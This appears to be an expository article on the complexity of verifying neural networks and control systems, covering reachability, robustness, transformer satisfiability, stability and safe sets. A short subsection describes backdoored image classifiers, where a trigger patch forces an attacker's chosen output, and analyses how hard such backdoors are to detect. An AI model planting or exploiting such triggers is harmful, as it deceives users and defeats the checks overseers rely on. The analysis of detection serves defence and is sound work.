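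The simulation uses small updates that each change only x₁ or only x₂. Each update is a continuous piecewise-affine function of one variable, and two neurons per layer can compute any such function. One neuron tracks how far the input lies beyond the current breakpoint, and the other adds up the result. A third neuron carries the other half of the tape unchanged. Three neurons per layer are therefore enough to run the machine, as the same researchers had already shown in 2025.

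Reachability from a single, exactly encoded starting state is therefore undecidable at width 3. The construction includes the fourth neuron because verification questions usually start from a region of states.

### Flagging invalid states

Certifying an image classifier, for instance, often means checking every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most some small amount. These images form a box, a region where each coordinate lies in an interval, and standard verification programs accept boxes as input.

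Almost no points in a box are valid encodings. Numbers whose first base-4 digit is valid (1 or 3) fill half of the interval from 0 to 1, and those whose first k digits are valid fill a fraction 2^(−k) of it. The numbers with only valid digits therefore have a total length of zero, although there are infinitely many of them.

The simulating network also produces outputs for all the other numbers, but these outputs don't correspond to anything the machine does. A run from an invalid state might enter the target box even though the machine never halts. The reduction would then fail, because reachability and halting would have different answers.

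Converting every state to a valid encoding first would not solve this. A box is connected, so a continuous function maps it to a connected set. There is a gap between any two valid encodings, so a continuous function that maps every point of the box to a valid encoding must map the whole box to a single encoding.

Bournez and colleagues instead let the invalid states run and mark them. Before each simulated step, the network checks the leading digit of each half of the tape. If x is the stored number and y = 4x, the error is

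err(y) = max(0, 1 − y) + max(0, 1/2 − |y − 5/2|).

This term is 0 when y is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, so that the leading digit is 1 or 3, and it is positive otherwise. A similar term checks the digits of the internal state. The new value of x₄ is the maximum of these errors and the old x₄, so x₄ never decreases. The target box contains only states with x₄ = 0, so a run can never enter it once x₄ is positive.

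For example, if x₁ starts at 1/8, then y is 1/2 and the error is 1/2. The flag rises to 1/2 in the first iteration and never drops below it.

The network takes longer to detect that a starting value of 0.85 is invalid, because its first three digits are 3, 1 and 2, and only the 2 is invalid. If the head moves left twice, the network removes the two valid digits, and x₁ goes from 0.85 to 0.4 and then to 0.6. Then y is 2.4 and the flag rises to 0.4. If the head never gets that far, the network never detects the 2, but the 2 doesn't affect the machine's behaviour either. Replacing every digit that the head never reaches with a 1 gives a valid encoding for which the machine passes through the same internal states. So an unflagged run enters the target exactly when the machine halts on some tape.

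The network has to spread this check over many iterations. A finite ReLU network can be 0 on a finite union of boxes and positive everywhere else, but the set of valid encodings is not such a union.

### Why the notation for the horizon matters

The horizon, T, is the number of iterations considered. In the bounded version of the problem, the input is a network, a start box, a target box and T, and the question is whether some run from the start box enters the target box within T iterations. Bournez and colleagues proved the results in the middle column for networks of width 4. The results for a single starting state follow from the same simulation.

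| How the input gives the horizon | Start anywhere in a box | Start at one given state |
|---|---|---|
| In unary, as T strokes | NP-complete | In P |
| In binary | NEXP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No bound | Undecidable | Undecidable |

EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

Suppose a controller acts 100 times a second and must stay safe for a year, which is T = 3,153,600,000 steps. Writing T takes more than three billion strokes in unary but only 32 digits in binary. The notation changes neither the network nor the work needed to follow a run, so writing the horizon in unary does not make any particular network easier to verify. Relative to the length of the input, however, that work is polynomial if T is written in unary and exponential if it is written in binary, which takes only about log₂ T digits.

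With a unary horizon, a yes answer has a short proof, namely a starting state with polynomially many digits from which the run enters the target. A successful run has a pattern of which neurons are on (have a positive input) and which are off at each iteration. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network is an affine function of the starting state. The conditions "this pattern occurs" and "the run ends in the target" are therefore linear inequalities, and a solvable list of rational linear inequalities always has a solution with polynomially many digits. An algorithm can check that solution by running the network exactly.

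The hardness proof uses a machine that checks whether the tape contains a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. The start box includes the encodings of all assignments, so finding a successful starting state means finding a satisfying assignment.

When the horizon is written in binary, the machine can read exponentially many symbols. The starting state may then need exponentially many digits, which is why the problem is NEXP-complete. If the input specifies the starting state, no search is needed, and simulation decides the problem in exponential time.

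For a start box, the unary result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, while the binary result rules one out unconditionally. Without a horizon, reachability is still semi-decidable because an algorithm can try more and more rational starting states for longer and longer times, but safety is not semi-decidable.

Approximating the answer is no easier than computing it exactly. Estimating the lowest value an output can reach, to within any fixed error below 1/4, is NP-hard when the horizon is written in unary, NEXP-hard when it is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no horizon.

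Siegelmann and Sontag's work implied that reachability is undecidable for iterated networks in general. The newer theorem shows that it remains undecidable even when the layers are only four neurons wide. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness at width 6 for a version of the problem that has a unary horizon and tolerates small errors.

### Neural differential equations

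A neural differential equation, x′ = f(x, t), uses a network to compute the velocity of a state instead of the next state. Computers approximate the solution in discrete steps, the simplest of which is the Euler step. With a step length of 1, it replaces x with x + f(x, t). If f(x, t) = Wx + b − x, the result is Wx + b, the affine part of a network layer. If f(x, t) = max(0, x) − x, the result is max(0, x). Alternating between these two kinds of velocity reproduces a network layer by layer.

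Bournez and colleagues use a related scheme, called Lie–Trotter splitting, to carry all three horizon results for start boxes over to discretised neural differential equations in five dimensions. They first replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor α instead of turning them into 0. The original function is still available, because

max(0, z) = (leaky(z) − αz)/(1 − α),

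but the network must keep z in an extra coordinate, which accounts for the fifth dimension.

This part of the proof has a gap. It assumes invertible weight matrices, and a leaky ReLU network with such matrices never sends two different states to the same state. But the simulating network can, for instance when the machine overwrites either a 0 or a 1 with the same symbol. Euler steps do not need this assumption, so they still give hardness for discretised equations.

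None of this shows that the differential equation itself is hard to verify. A step length of 1 is coarse, and the exact solution may end up in a different place from the stepped one. It is open in any dimension whether exact solutions can simulate a Turing machine when the velocity is piecewise affine and changes continuously with the state. The three-dimensional systems of Asarin, Maler and Pnueli can simulate one, but their velocity jumps at the borders between regions.

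### Stability

Engineers also want to know whether a system settles down. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) studied systems with no constant term, x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k)), where σ clamps each coordinate between −1 and 1. They proved Eduardo Sontag's conjecture that no algorithm can decide from the matrix A whether every run converges to the origin. The same holds for global asymptotic stability, which also requires runs that start near the origin to stay near it.

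Stability concerns every starting configuration, not just one as in the halting problem. The proof therefore relies on P. K. Hooper's 1966 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine halts from every possible configuration, including those that never arise when the machine runs normally.

As in the width-4 network, one coordinate is an error flag, which stays at 0 while the other coordinates represent a configuration that has not halted. Another coordinate, z, acts as a switch. While z is 1, the simulation continues, and once z is 0, every other coordinate becomes 0 at the next step. An error pushes z below 1, and z then falls to 0 at least as fast as under the rule

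h(z) = 0 for z from 0 to 1/2, and h(z) = 2z − 1 for z from 1/2 to 1.

Under this rule, 0.9 becomes 0.8, then 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Only runs without errors avoid the origin, and such a run exists exactly when the machine has a configuration from which it never halts. (Runs with z = −1 mirror those with z = 1.) The several layers of this construction fit into one matrix, A, because the state stores the values of every layer and A passes them around in a cycle.

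Global asymptotic stability is nevertheless semi-decidable, so an algorithm can confirm every stable system. It first checks that all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1, so that runs starting near the origin converge to it. It then computes the set of states reachable from the whole cube after one step, two steps and so on. If this set lies strictly inside the cube at some step, the clamps have no further effect and every run converges. This eventually happens for every stable system. For safety, an algorithm can instead confirm every unsafe system, by simulating it.

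Some of these systems bring every starting state exactly to the origin within a fixed number of steps, but no computable function of the number of variables bounds that number. For any computable function, such as 2^n, there are infinitely many n for which some system of this kind with n variables needs more steps than the function allows. If a computable bound existed, running every system for that long would decide which of them reach the origin, and this problem is undecidable.

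If A is symmetric, its eigenvalues alone determine whether the system is stable, so the problem is decidable. Blondel and colleagues left open whether the general problem is undecidable for some fixed number of variables.

### Expanding, contractive and trained networks

The width-4 construction works only because it expands distances. Removing a symbol from the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4. A difference of 4^(−k) between two starting states can therefore change what the machine does after k moves, and a rounding error grows at the same rate as that difference.

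A network that never increases the distance between two states cannot bring distant digits to the front in this way. Some designers impose this condition by limiting the norms of the weight matrices in deep equilibrium models, which apply one block of layers until the output stops changing, and in normalising flows, which transform simple random noise into realistic data through invertible steps. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability for such networks is neither NEXP-hard nor undecidable, but they have not proved it.

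Verification takes polynomial time for networks of width 1. In a companion paper, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete at widths 3 and 4. Its complexity at width 2 is still an open question. Their results do not cover softmax or attention, which are standard parts of the Transformer networks behind language models.

Trained networks are another open case. Bournez and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the network simulates a machine, and their theorem does not show that training, which adjusts the weights to fit data, ever produces such a network. They note that verification programs slow down mainly as networks get deeper, which agrees with the theorem, but that a worst-case result cannot explain how these programs behave on trained networks. They suggest studying how the difficulty depends on the number of unstable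 neurons, those that are on for some states in the start box and off for others, because this number largely determines how long the programs take in practice.

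## The NP-hardness of checking one pass through a neural network

Verifying a neural network is hard even if the network runs only once. A single pass through a ReLU network always ends, so the following problem is decidable, but it is NP-complete.

Input: a network, a box of inputs, and a set of bad outputs described by linear inequalities.

Question: does some input in the box produce a bad output?

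A yes answer means the network is unsafe. Deciding whether it is safe, meaning that no input in the box produces a bad output, is therefore coNP-complete.

### Robustness as a reachability question

For many tasks, nobody can write down exactly which outputs are correct. Bollig remarks that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise them. Robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer, is easier to define.

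Suppose an image classifier computes a score for each kind of animal and outputs the kind with the highest score. It classifies a photo as a dog, and we want to know whether it would still do so if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 1%. The box contains every image these changes can produce, and an output is bad if some other animal scores at least as high as the dog.

This set of bad outputs is a list of alternatives, since the cat might score as high as the dog, or the fox might. One could check each animal separately, but Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show that a few extra neurons can combine such conditions. If two conditions have the form y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, then

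−max(0, −y₁) − max(0, −y₂)

is at least 0 exactly when both hold. They handle "not" with one more input, and "and" and "not" together can express "or". Any logical combination of linear conditions thus becomes the question of whether a single output can reach 0.

### Why unsafe networks have short proofs

The problem is in NP if every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe. A bad input can serve as this proof, since running the network on it shows that the output is bad. But inputs are real numbers, so we must also prove that every unsafe network has a bad input with few digits.

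The pattern of which neurons are on takes only one bit per neuron and avoids this difficulty, as it did for iterated networks with a unary horizon. If a neuron that receives z is on, its output is z and z ≥ 0. If it is off, its output is 0 and z ≤ 0. Together with the inequalities for the box and the bad outputs, these conditions form a linear program solvable in polynomial time. The linear program also has a solution with polynomially many digits, so a short bad input exists after all.

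The number of ReLUs therefore limits how hard the problem can be. A network with k of them has at most 2^k patterns, so trying every pattern takes at most 1,024 linear programs for 10 ReLUs and about 10^90 for 300. If k is bounded, the problem is in P. An affine network has no ReLUs and needs only one linear program.

### From a logical formula to a network

The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, in which each clause has the form "this or this or this". The version here follows Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. It consists of two kinds of building block:

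- For each clause "a or b or c", a block computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). The result is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0.
- For each variable x, a block computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2. Between 0 and 1 the result is negative, and it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Two ReLUs are enough, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

The variable blocks rule out fractional inputs. A box constraint can't do this, because any interval that contains 0 and 1 also contains the values between them. Without the variable blocks, every input could be 1/2. The three terms in each clause would then add up to 3/2, and every clause block would output 1 even for a formula that no assignment satisfies.

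The network's output y is the sum of the outputs of all the blocks. With m clauses, y is at most m, and it equals m exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The reduction therefore uses y = m as the bad output.

For example, take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

Its clause blocks simplify to 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), 1 − max(0, a − b + c − 1) and 1 − max(0, b − c − d). Three inputs give these results:

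| a, b, c, d | Sum of the variable blocks | Clause blocks | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | −2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The input 1, 1, 1, 0 produces the bad output, 3, so it satisfies the formula. This network has 11 ReLUs, two for each variable and one for each clause. The same construction works for any formula, so a polynomial-time algorithm for verifying networks would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

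### Reluplex and the repaired proof

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that the problem is NP-complete and introduces a verification program of the same name. The program extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off, only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

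Katz and colleagues' theorem was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found mistakes in both halves of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the bad input as the short proof, but they did not show that this input can be written with few digits.

The mistake in the hardness proof concerned the block that was supposed to exclude fractions. It computed

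max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

for a small number ε, and the reduction required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues believed that this held only for x within ε of 0 or 1. In fact it holds for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the block outputs 0 at x = 1/2, so an input of all halves would appear to satisfy every formula.

Sälzer and Lange replaced this block with |x − 1/2| − 1/2. Katz and colleagues repaired it differently in a longer version of their paper but still gave no bound on the digits.

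### Small and simple networks

The network built from the formula has one hidden layer and one output, so verification is NP-hard even for networks of that shape. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard if every weight and constant must be 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. It also remains NP-hard if each neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weights. Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find a class of networks that is both useful in practice and verifiable in polynomial time.

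Checking a network is easier when every layer is one neuron wide. Each layer then computes max(0, az + b), which either never rises or never falls as z increases. A stack of such layers has the same property, and each layer adds at most one breakpoint, so an algorithm can check each linear piece.

Bournez and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer, even with a single input between 0 and 1. They store an assignment to all n variables in this one number, using the same base-4 encoding as for a tape, and successive layers extract the digits one at a time. Only 2^n numbers are valid encodings. A block two neurons wide, repeated n times, outputs 0 only very close to these numbers, which excludes the rest of the interval. Three neurons per layer are enough for hardness if the input is known to be a valid encoding, but for inputs from the whole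 interval, widths 2 and 3 are still open.

Networks that control machines often have few inputs. If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers h are fixed, a ReLU network can be verified in polynomial time, but the power may be very high. The network divides its input space into regions and computes an affine function on each. With at most n neurons in each hidden layer, there are at most about n^(hd) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves linear programs in each. Each collision-avoidance network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51 regions.

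A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^d times n². Froese and colleagues give evidence that no such algorithm exists, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a graph whose vertices fall into k groups and consider the problem of choosing one vertex from each group so that all the chosen vertices are connected. From the graph they construct a network with only k inputs, whose highest possible output is

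k + k(k − 1)/2

if such a choice exists and at least 1 lower otherwise. For k = 4, the network reaches 10 if the choice exists and at most 9 if it doesn't.

Each input stands for the vertex chosen from one group. The construction numbers the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum, which lets a few neurons detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. The target value is the number of chosen vertices plus the number of edges between them.

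This reduction shows that the problem is W[1]-hard, so an algorithm of the better kind would yield similar algorithms for a large class of problems, including this graph problem. Most researchers think no such algorithms exist. Froese and colleagues also argued that listing all the regions is close to the best possible method, but their argument assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's algorithms for 3-SAT refute. The W[1]-hardness proof does not use the hypothesis.

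Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can be arbitrarily deep.

### Smooth activation functions and rounding

Many networks use a smooth function such as tanh or the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), instead of ReLU. These functions are not made of straight pieces, so guessing a pattern does not produce a linear program, and it is unclear whether any algorithm can decide the exact question.

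In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The problem was still open in 2023. Isac and colleagues showed that such an algorithm exists if and only if verification is decidable for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction is simple, because statements with exponentials can describe all four functions. For the other, verification must be able to express logarithms and products. For x between 0 and 1,

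sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x.

A verification question can require that x = sigmoid(a) and x = tanh(b), so that a − 2b + ln(x + 1) equals ln x. Since ln(uv) = ln u + ln v, logarithms can also express multiplication.

The proof needs the less common function ln(max(0, x) + 1). If networks use only the other three functions, a yes answer to Tarski's problem would still imply that verification is decidable, but nobody has proved the reverse. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the answer to Tarski's problem is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

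Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) report in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activation functions. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and lies inside PSPACE.

Real computers round every number to a fixed number of bits, which leaves only finitely many inputs. This makes the problem decidable for any of these functions, but not necessarily easy. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for rounded networks if the specification may refer to individual bits. For an ordinary 8-bit ReLU network with linear conditions, deciding whether a bad input exists is still in NP, because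 any such input is a short proof that can be checked quickly.

### Transformers

A ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can read a text of any length, so the amount of computation in one pass has no fixed limit. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which read a sequence of symbols and output a number. They considered the problem of deciding whether any sequence makes a given encoder output 1.

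| Allowed sequences and arithmetic | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| At most n symbols, with n written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| At most n symbols, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Any length, numbers with a fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXP-hard |

The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem, in which neighbouring tiles have to match. The sequence lists the tiles, and the encoder checks whether they do. To find the right neighbours, it uses each symbol's position and the sum of all positions up to it. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. With a fixed number of bits, the problem becomes decidable because the encoder can distinguish only finitely many positions.

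Attention lets a transformer combine information from different positions, giving more weight to some than to others. The exact-arithmetic proof uses hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the positions with the highest score. It therefore doesn't show that verification is undecidable for exact-arithmetic encoders with softmax attention, which most transformers use and which gives every position some weight. Models that also have a decoder are at least as hard to verify as encoders alone, because they include encoders as a special case.

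### Backdoors and uncertain weights

Some questions about a single pass are no harder than robustness. For example, a lender may need to show that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm proves that checking this for ReLU networks is coNP-complete.

Detecting a backdoor is harder than finding a failure of robustness. A classifier with a backdoor works normally until somebody adds a trigger to the picture, such as a small patch of certain pixels. The trigger makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen category whatever else the picture shows. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether some patch works for every picture, so a proposed patch has to be tested on all pictures, whereas a single bad input is enough to show a failure of robustness.

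Wurm shows that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, when the patch's pixels come from a finite list of values. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time method can reliably detect backdoors, even with a perfect robustness checker that answers each query instantly. It is open whether the problem is equally hard when the pixels can take any real value.

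All these results assume that the weights are known exactly. But a memory fault can change a stored weight, and analogue chips reproduce every weight only approximately. Wurm considers a network that reads its weights from P stored parameters, each of which can take any value in a given interval. The question is whether some choice of parameter values and some allowed input make the output satisfy given linear conditions.

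This problem is ∃ℝ-complete for networks in which every neuron simply outputs the weighted sum it receives, and also for ReLU networks. It remains so under all of the following restrictions together:

- Each parameter supplies the weight of at most two connections.
- Each interval extends at most P^(−c) on either side of its central value, where c is any positive constant fixed in advance.
- The conditions on the output are linear equations.

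Wurm also classifies the matching safety question for ReLU networks, whether the output is acceptable for every choice of parameters and every allowed input. This problem is complete for ∀ℝ even if a single strict linear inequality defines the acceptable outputs. The class ∀ℝ contains the complements of the problems in ∃ℝ.

With exact weights, a network without ReLUs is affine and can be checked with one linear program. With uncertain weights, even this network is hard to verify because it multiplies unknown numbers together. Suppose v and w are unknown values in the network and q is an uncertain weight. One connection multiplies v by q, and another multiplies a constant input of 1 by q, so the outputs include qv and q. If the conditions require q = w and qv = 1, then vw = 1. Equations of this form, together with sums such as u + v = w, can encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

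Many verification programs that settle every case translate a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program, which uses whole-number variables to record which neurons are on. Treating the weights as unknowns too would introduce products of unknowns, which a mixed-integer linear program does not allow. Wurm's theorem implies that no other efficient translation of this version of the problem into mixed-integer linear programs exists unless ∃ℝ equals NP. More precise hardware does not avoid the worst case, since the intervals in the theorem can be very narrow. Random errors do not make exact verification easy either (Soltanalian, 2026, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*).

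The proof relies on parameters that are each used in two connections. Such sharing is common in image networks, whose convolutional layers apply the same few weights across the image. The complexity is unknown if each parameter has its own interval and is used in only one connection, or if only one parameter is uncertain.

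## Finding a safe set and checking one

A controller that must keep a machine safe for ever needs a set of states that it can stay inside. This involves three separate tasks:

- computing the maximal safe set
- checking whether a proposed set is control invariant
- finding any control invariant set that is large enough to be useful.

The maximal safe set identifies exactly which states no controller can keep safe, but a safe controller needs only a control invariant set that contains no unsafe states. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) note in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* that such a set is typically easier to find than the maximal one.

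### Removing doomed states

The standard method for computing the maximal safe set starts with the set V(0) of all states that are not unsafe and repeatedly removes the states that no allowed input can keep inside the remaining set. Let V(k+1) contain the states in V(0) from which some allowed input leads into V(k). Then V(k) contains exactly the states from which a controller can avoid failure for at least k steps, so it always includes the maximal safe set. If V(k+1) equals V(k), no later stage removes anything, and V(k) is the maximal safe set.

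For the 100-litre tank with the slow valve, this takes three stages. The table shows the highest level that each stage permits at each flow:

| Flow (litres per minute) | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| 6 | 100 | 94 | 90 | 88 |

V(4) is the same as V(3), which is the set K.

The iteration may never finish if the state is a real number. Take

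x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with u(k) between −1/2 and 1/2,

where a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1. The state could be the tilt of a balanced pole, which doubles at every step unless a motor pushes back. The strongest push takes a positive x to 2x − 1/2. If V(k) is the set |x| ≤ b, then V(k+1) is the set |x| ≤ b/2 + 1/4. The bounds run 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. After k stages the bound is 1/2 + 2^(−k−1), which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

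Every stage therefore still contains doomed states. For example, 0.51 is in V(5), but even under the strongest push it moves to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and then 1.14. An engineer who stopped at V(5) because the bound had just changed by less than 0.02 would wrongly treat 0.51 as safe.

Checking the right answer is much easier than computing it by this method. If |x| ≤ 0.5, the controller can choose u = −x, which makes the next state 2x − x = x, so the set |x| ≤ 0.5 is control invariant.

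Another method starts with a small control invariant set and expands it. The set |x| ≤ 0.1 is control invariant for the same reason. The controller can reach it in one step from exactly the states with |x| ≤ 0.3, and repeating the calculation gives bounds of 0.4, 0.45 and so on. Each of these sets is control invariant because the controller can move from any state in it to the smaller set before it, so the expansion can stop at any stage with a valid result.

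If the inward iteration removes a state, that state is doomed. When the sets of states and inputs are closed and bounded and the rule is continuous, the iteration removes each doomed state at some stage. It never removes a safe state, but unless the iteration stops, no stage shows that a remaining state is safe.

Raković and Villanueva (2017) proved in *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* that, for systems without inputs whose rule is a polynomial, the iteration stops if every run from the permitted region converges to a stable resting point inside it. Under this condition, all runs are close to that point after some fixed number of steps, and a run that has stayed in the region until then never leaves. The stages can still be hard to write down, because the degree of the polynomials that describe them grows exponentially. With a quadratic rule, the degree passes a million after 20 stages.

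Extra state variables also increase the computation each stage needs, and delays add many of them. If a steering command takes effect τ steps late, the state must include the last τ commands, since they will still affect the car. Liu and colleagues showed that, for linear systems, the iteration can instead run on a prediction of the state τ steps ahead, which has no more variables than the original state. Then τ + 2 set intersections give the maximal safe set of the delayed system.

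### Checking a polytope

For linear systems, engineers often propose a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, as the safe set. They can describe it by listing either its corners or the linear inequalities that its points satisfy. One list can be far longer than the other. For example, a cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners but only 2n sides, each of which gives one inequality.

Checking whether a polytope is a safe set takes polynomial time if its description lists the corners, as Gutman and Cwikel showed in 1986. For each corner, solving a linear program finds an input that leads back into the polytope, if one exists. Every other state in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, and the same weighted average of the corners' inputs works for it.

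Checking whether a polytope is control invariant is coNP-complete if the polytope is described by inequalities. Villanueva and Houska (2026) proved this in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* by a reduction from a coNP-complete containment problem. The problem is to decide whether a polytope Q with corners v₁, …, v_m contains the cube P of all points whose n coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

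The reduction uses a system whose state has two parts, p and z, each a list of n numbers. An input consists of m weights w₁, …, w_m, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. The rule is

p(k+1) = 0

z(k+1) = p(k) − (w₁v₁ + … + w_m v_m).

The proposed set consists of the states with p in the cube and z = 0. Q is the set of weighted sums of the corners, so the controller can make the next z equal to 0 if and only if p is in Q. The proposed set is therefore control invariant exactly when Q contains the cube.

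In two dimensions, P is a square. Let Q be the diamond with corners (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). From p = (1, 1), the controller gives weight 1/2 to each of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the next z is 0. If the diamond's corners are instead 1.5 from the centre, the coordinates of any point in it add up to at most 1.5, but those of (1, 1) add up to 2, so no input works. A square has four corners to test, but a cube in 50 dimensions has about 10^15.

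A set that fails the check has a short disproof: a corner of the set and a proof that no allowed input there keeps the next state in the set. The proof is a weighted sum of inequalities that gives a contradiction. For the doubling system and the proposed set |x| ≤ 0.75, one such corner is x = 0.75. The next state must satisfy 1.5 + u ≤ 0.75, and the input must satisfy −u ≤ 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1.25, which is false, so no allowed input keeps the next state in the set.

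The problem remains coNP-complete even if the system has no more inputs than state variables, or if it is controllable, meaning that unlimited inputs could steer it from any state to any other. In the reduction, z is exactly 0 throughout the proposed set, but a thin enough layer around z = 0 gives the same answers.

Computing the maximal safe set of a linear system is at least as hard as checking whether a given polytope is control invariant. A polytope is control invariant exactly when it equals its own largest control invariant subset. An algorithm that computed this subset exactly in polynomial time, in a form that is quick to compare with a list of inequalities, would therefore also solve the checking problem in polynomial time.

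Villanueva and Houska conclude that sets used in model predictive control are hard to check. This method plans a few steps ahead and requires each plan to end in a control invariant set. But engineers often build these sets around a fixed linear controller, u = Kx, and then the check is easy. If linear inequalities also describe the allowed inputs, one linear program per inequality is enough to show that this controller never leaves the set or exceeds its limits. The difficulty in the theorem comes from having to find a suitable input for every state, and whoever proposes the set can remove it by supplying such a controller as well. (Not every control invariant polytope has a linear controller that works throughout.)

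### Nonlinear systems and grids

Engineers often know a nonlinear rule only approximately, from measurements or rounded calculations. *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2007) studies what a program can compute if it can obtain the rule and the permitted region to any accuracy but never exactly. Such a program can compute outer approximations that shrink to the maximal safe set, as the iteration does, but in general it cannot compute inner approximations that grow to fill that set.

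An example that Collins gives in *On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets* shows why. It concerns reachable sets, but it works for safe sets too. The rule is

f(x) = x + x² − 9x⁴ + ε.

Suppose the state must stay between −0.3 and 0.1. If ε = 0, a run that starts between −0.3 and 0 rises slowly towards 0 and never passes it, so the maximal safe set is the interval from −0.3 to 0. If ε is one billionth, every step raises the state by at least that much, so every run eventually leaves the permitted region and the maximal safe set is empty. A run from −0.25 takes about 100,000 steps to leave.

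A program that confirms a state is safe when ε = 0 has read only finitely many digits of ε, so it would also wrongly confirm that the state is safe for some tiny positive ε.

Collins proved that the best inner approximation such a program can compute is the robust viability kernel. This kernel is built from closed and bounded sets inside the permitted region. It is the union of all such sets in which, from every state, some input leads to the set's interior rather than its edge. For the doubling system, the kernel is |x| < 0.5, which is the maximal safe set without its two endpoints. For the creeping system with ε = 0, the kernel is empty. A program that has an exact formula for the rule might still find the whole safe set, but Collins warns that the result may have no physical meaning.

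Requiring a margin can also let the inward iteration produce a control invariant set after finitely many stages. In *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues (2023) keep a state only if some input takes it to a point at least a distance r inside the current set's boundary. With r = 0.05, the bounds for the doubling system are 1, 0.725, 0.5875, 0.519 and 0.484. The last bound is below 0.5, so the set is control invariant after four stages, though slightly smaller than the maximal one.

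For nonlinear systems, Brown and colleagues divide the region into boxes. They keep a box if they can prove that a single input takes every point in it back into the region, and discard it if no input takes any of its points back. They split the remaining boxes in half and test them again, leaving out any that are still undecided when they become too small to matter.

Many other methods place a grid over the state space and compute only at the grid points. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, explain that these methods' guarantees hold only in the limit, as the grid spacing shrinks to 0. At any nonzero spacing, the methods may classify unsafe states as safe.

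Rounding alone can cause this error. If grid points for the doubling system are 0.03 apart, 0.51 is a grid point. The strongest push takes the state from 0.51 to 0.52, which rounds back to 0.51. A method that rounds every move to the nearest grid point would therefore show the controller holding the state at 0.51 for ever, when the real state becomes unsafe after six steps.

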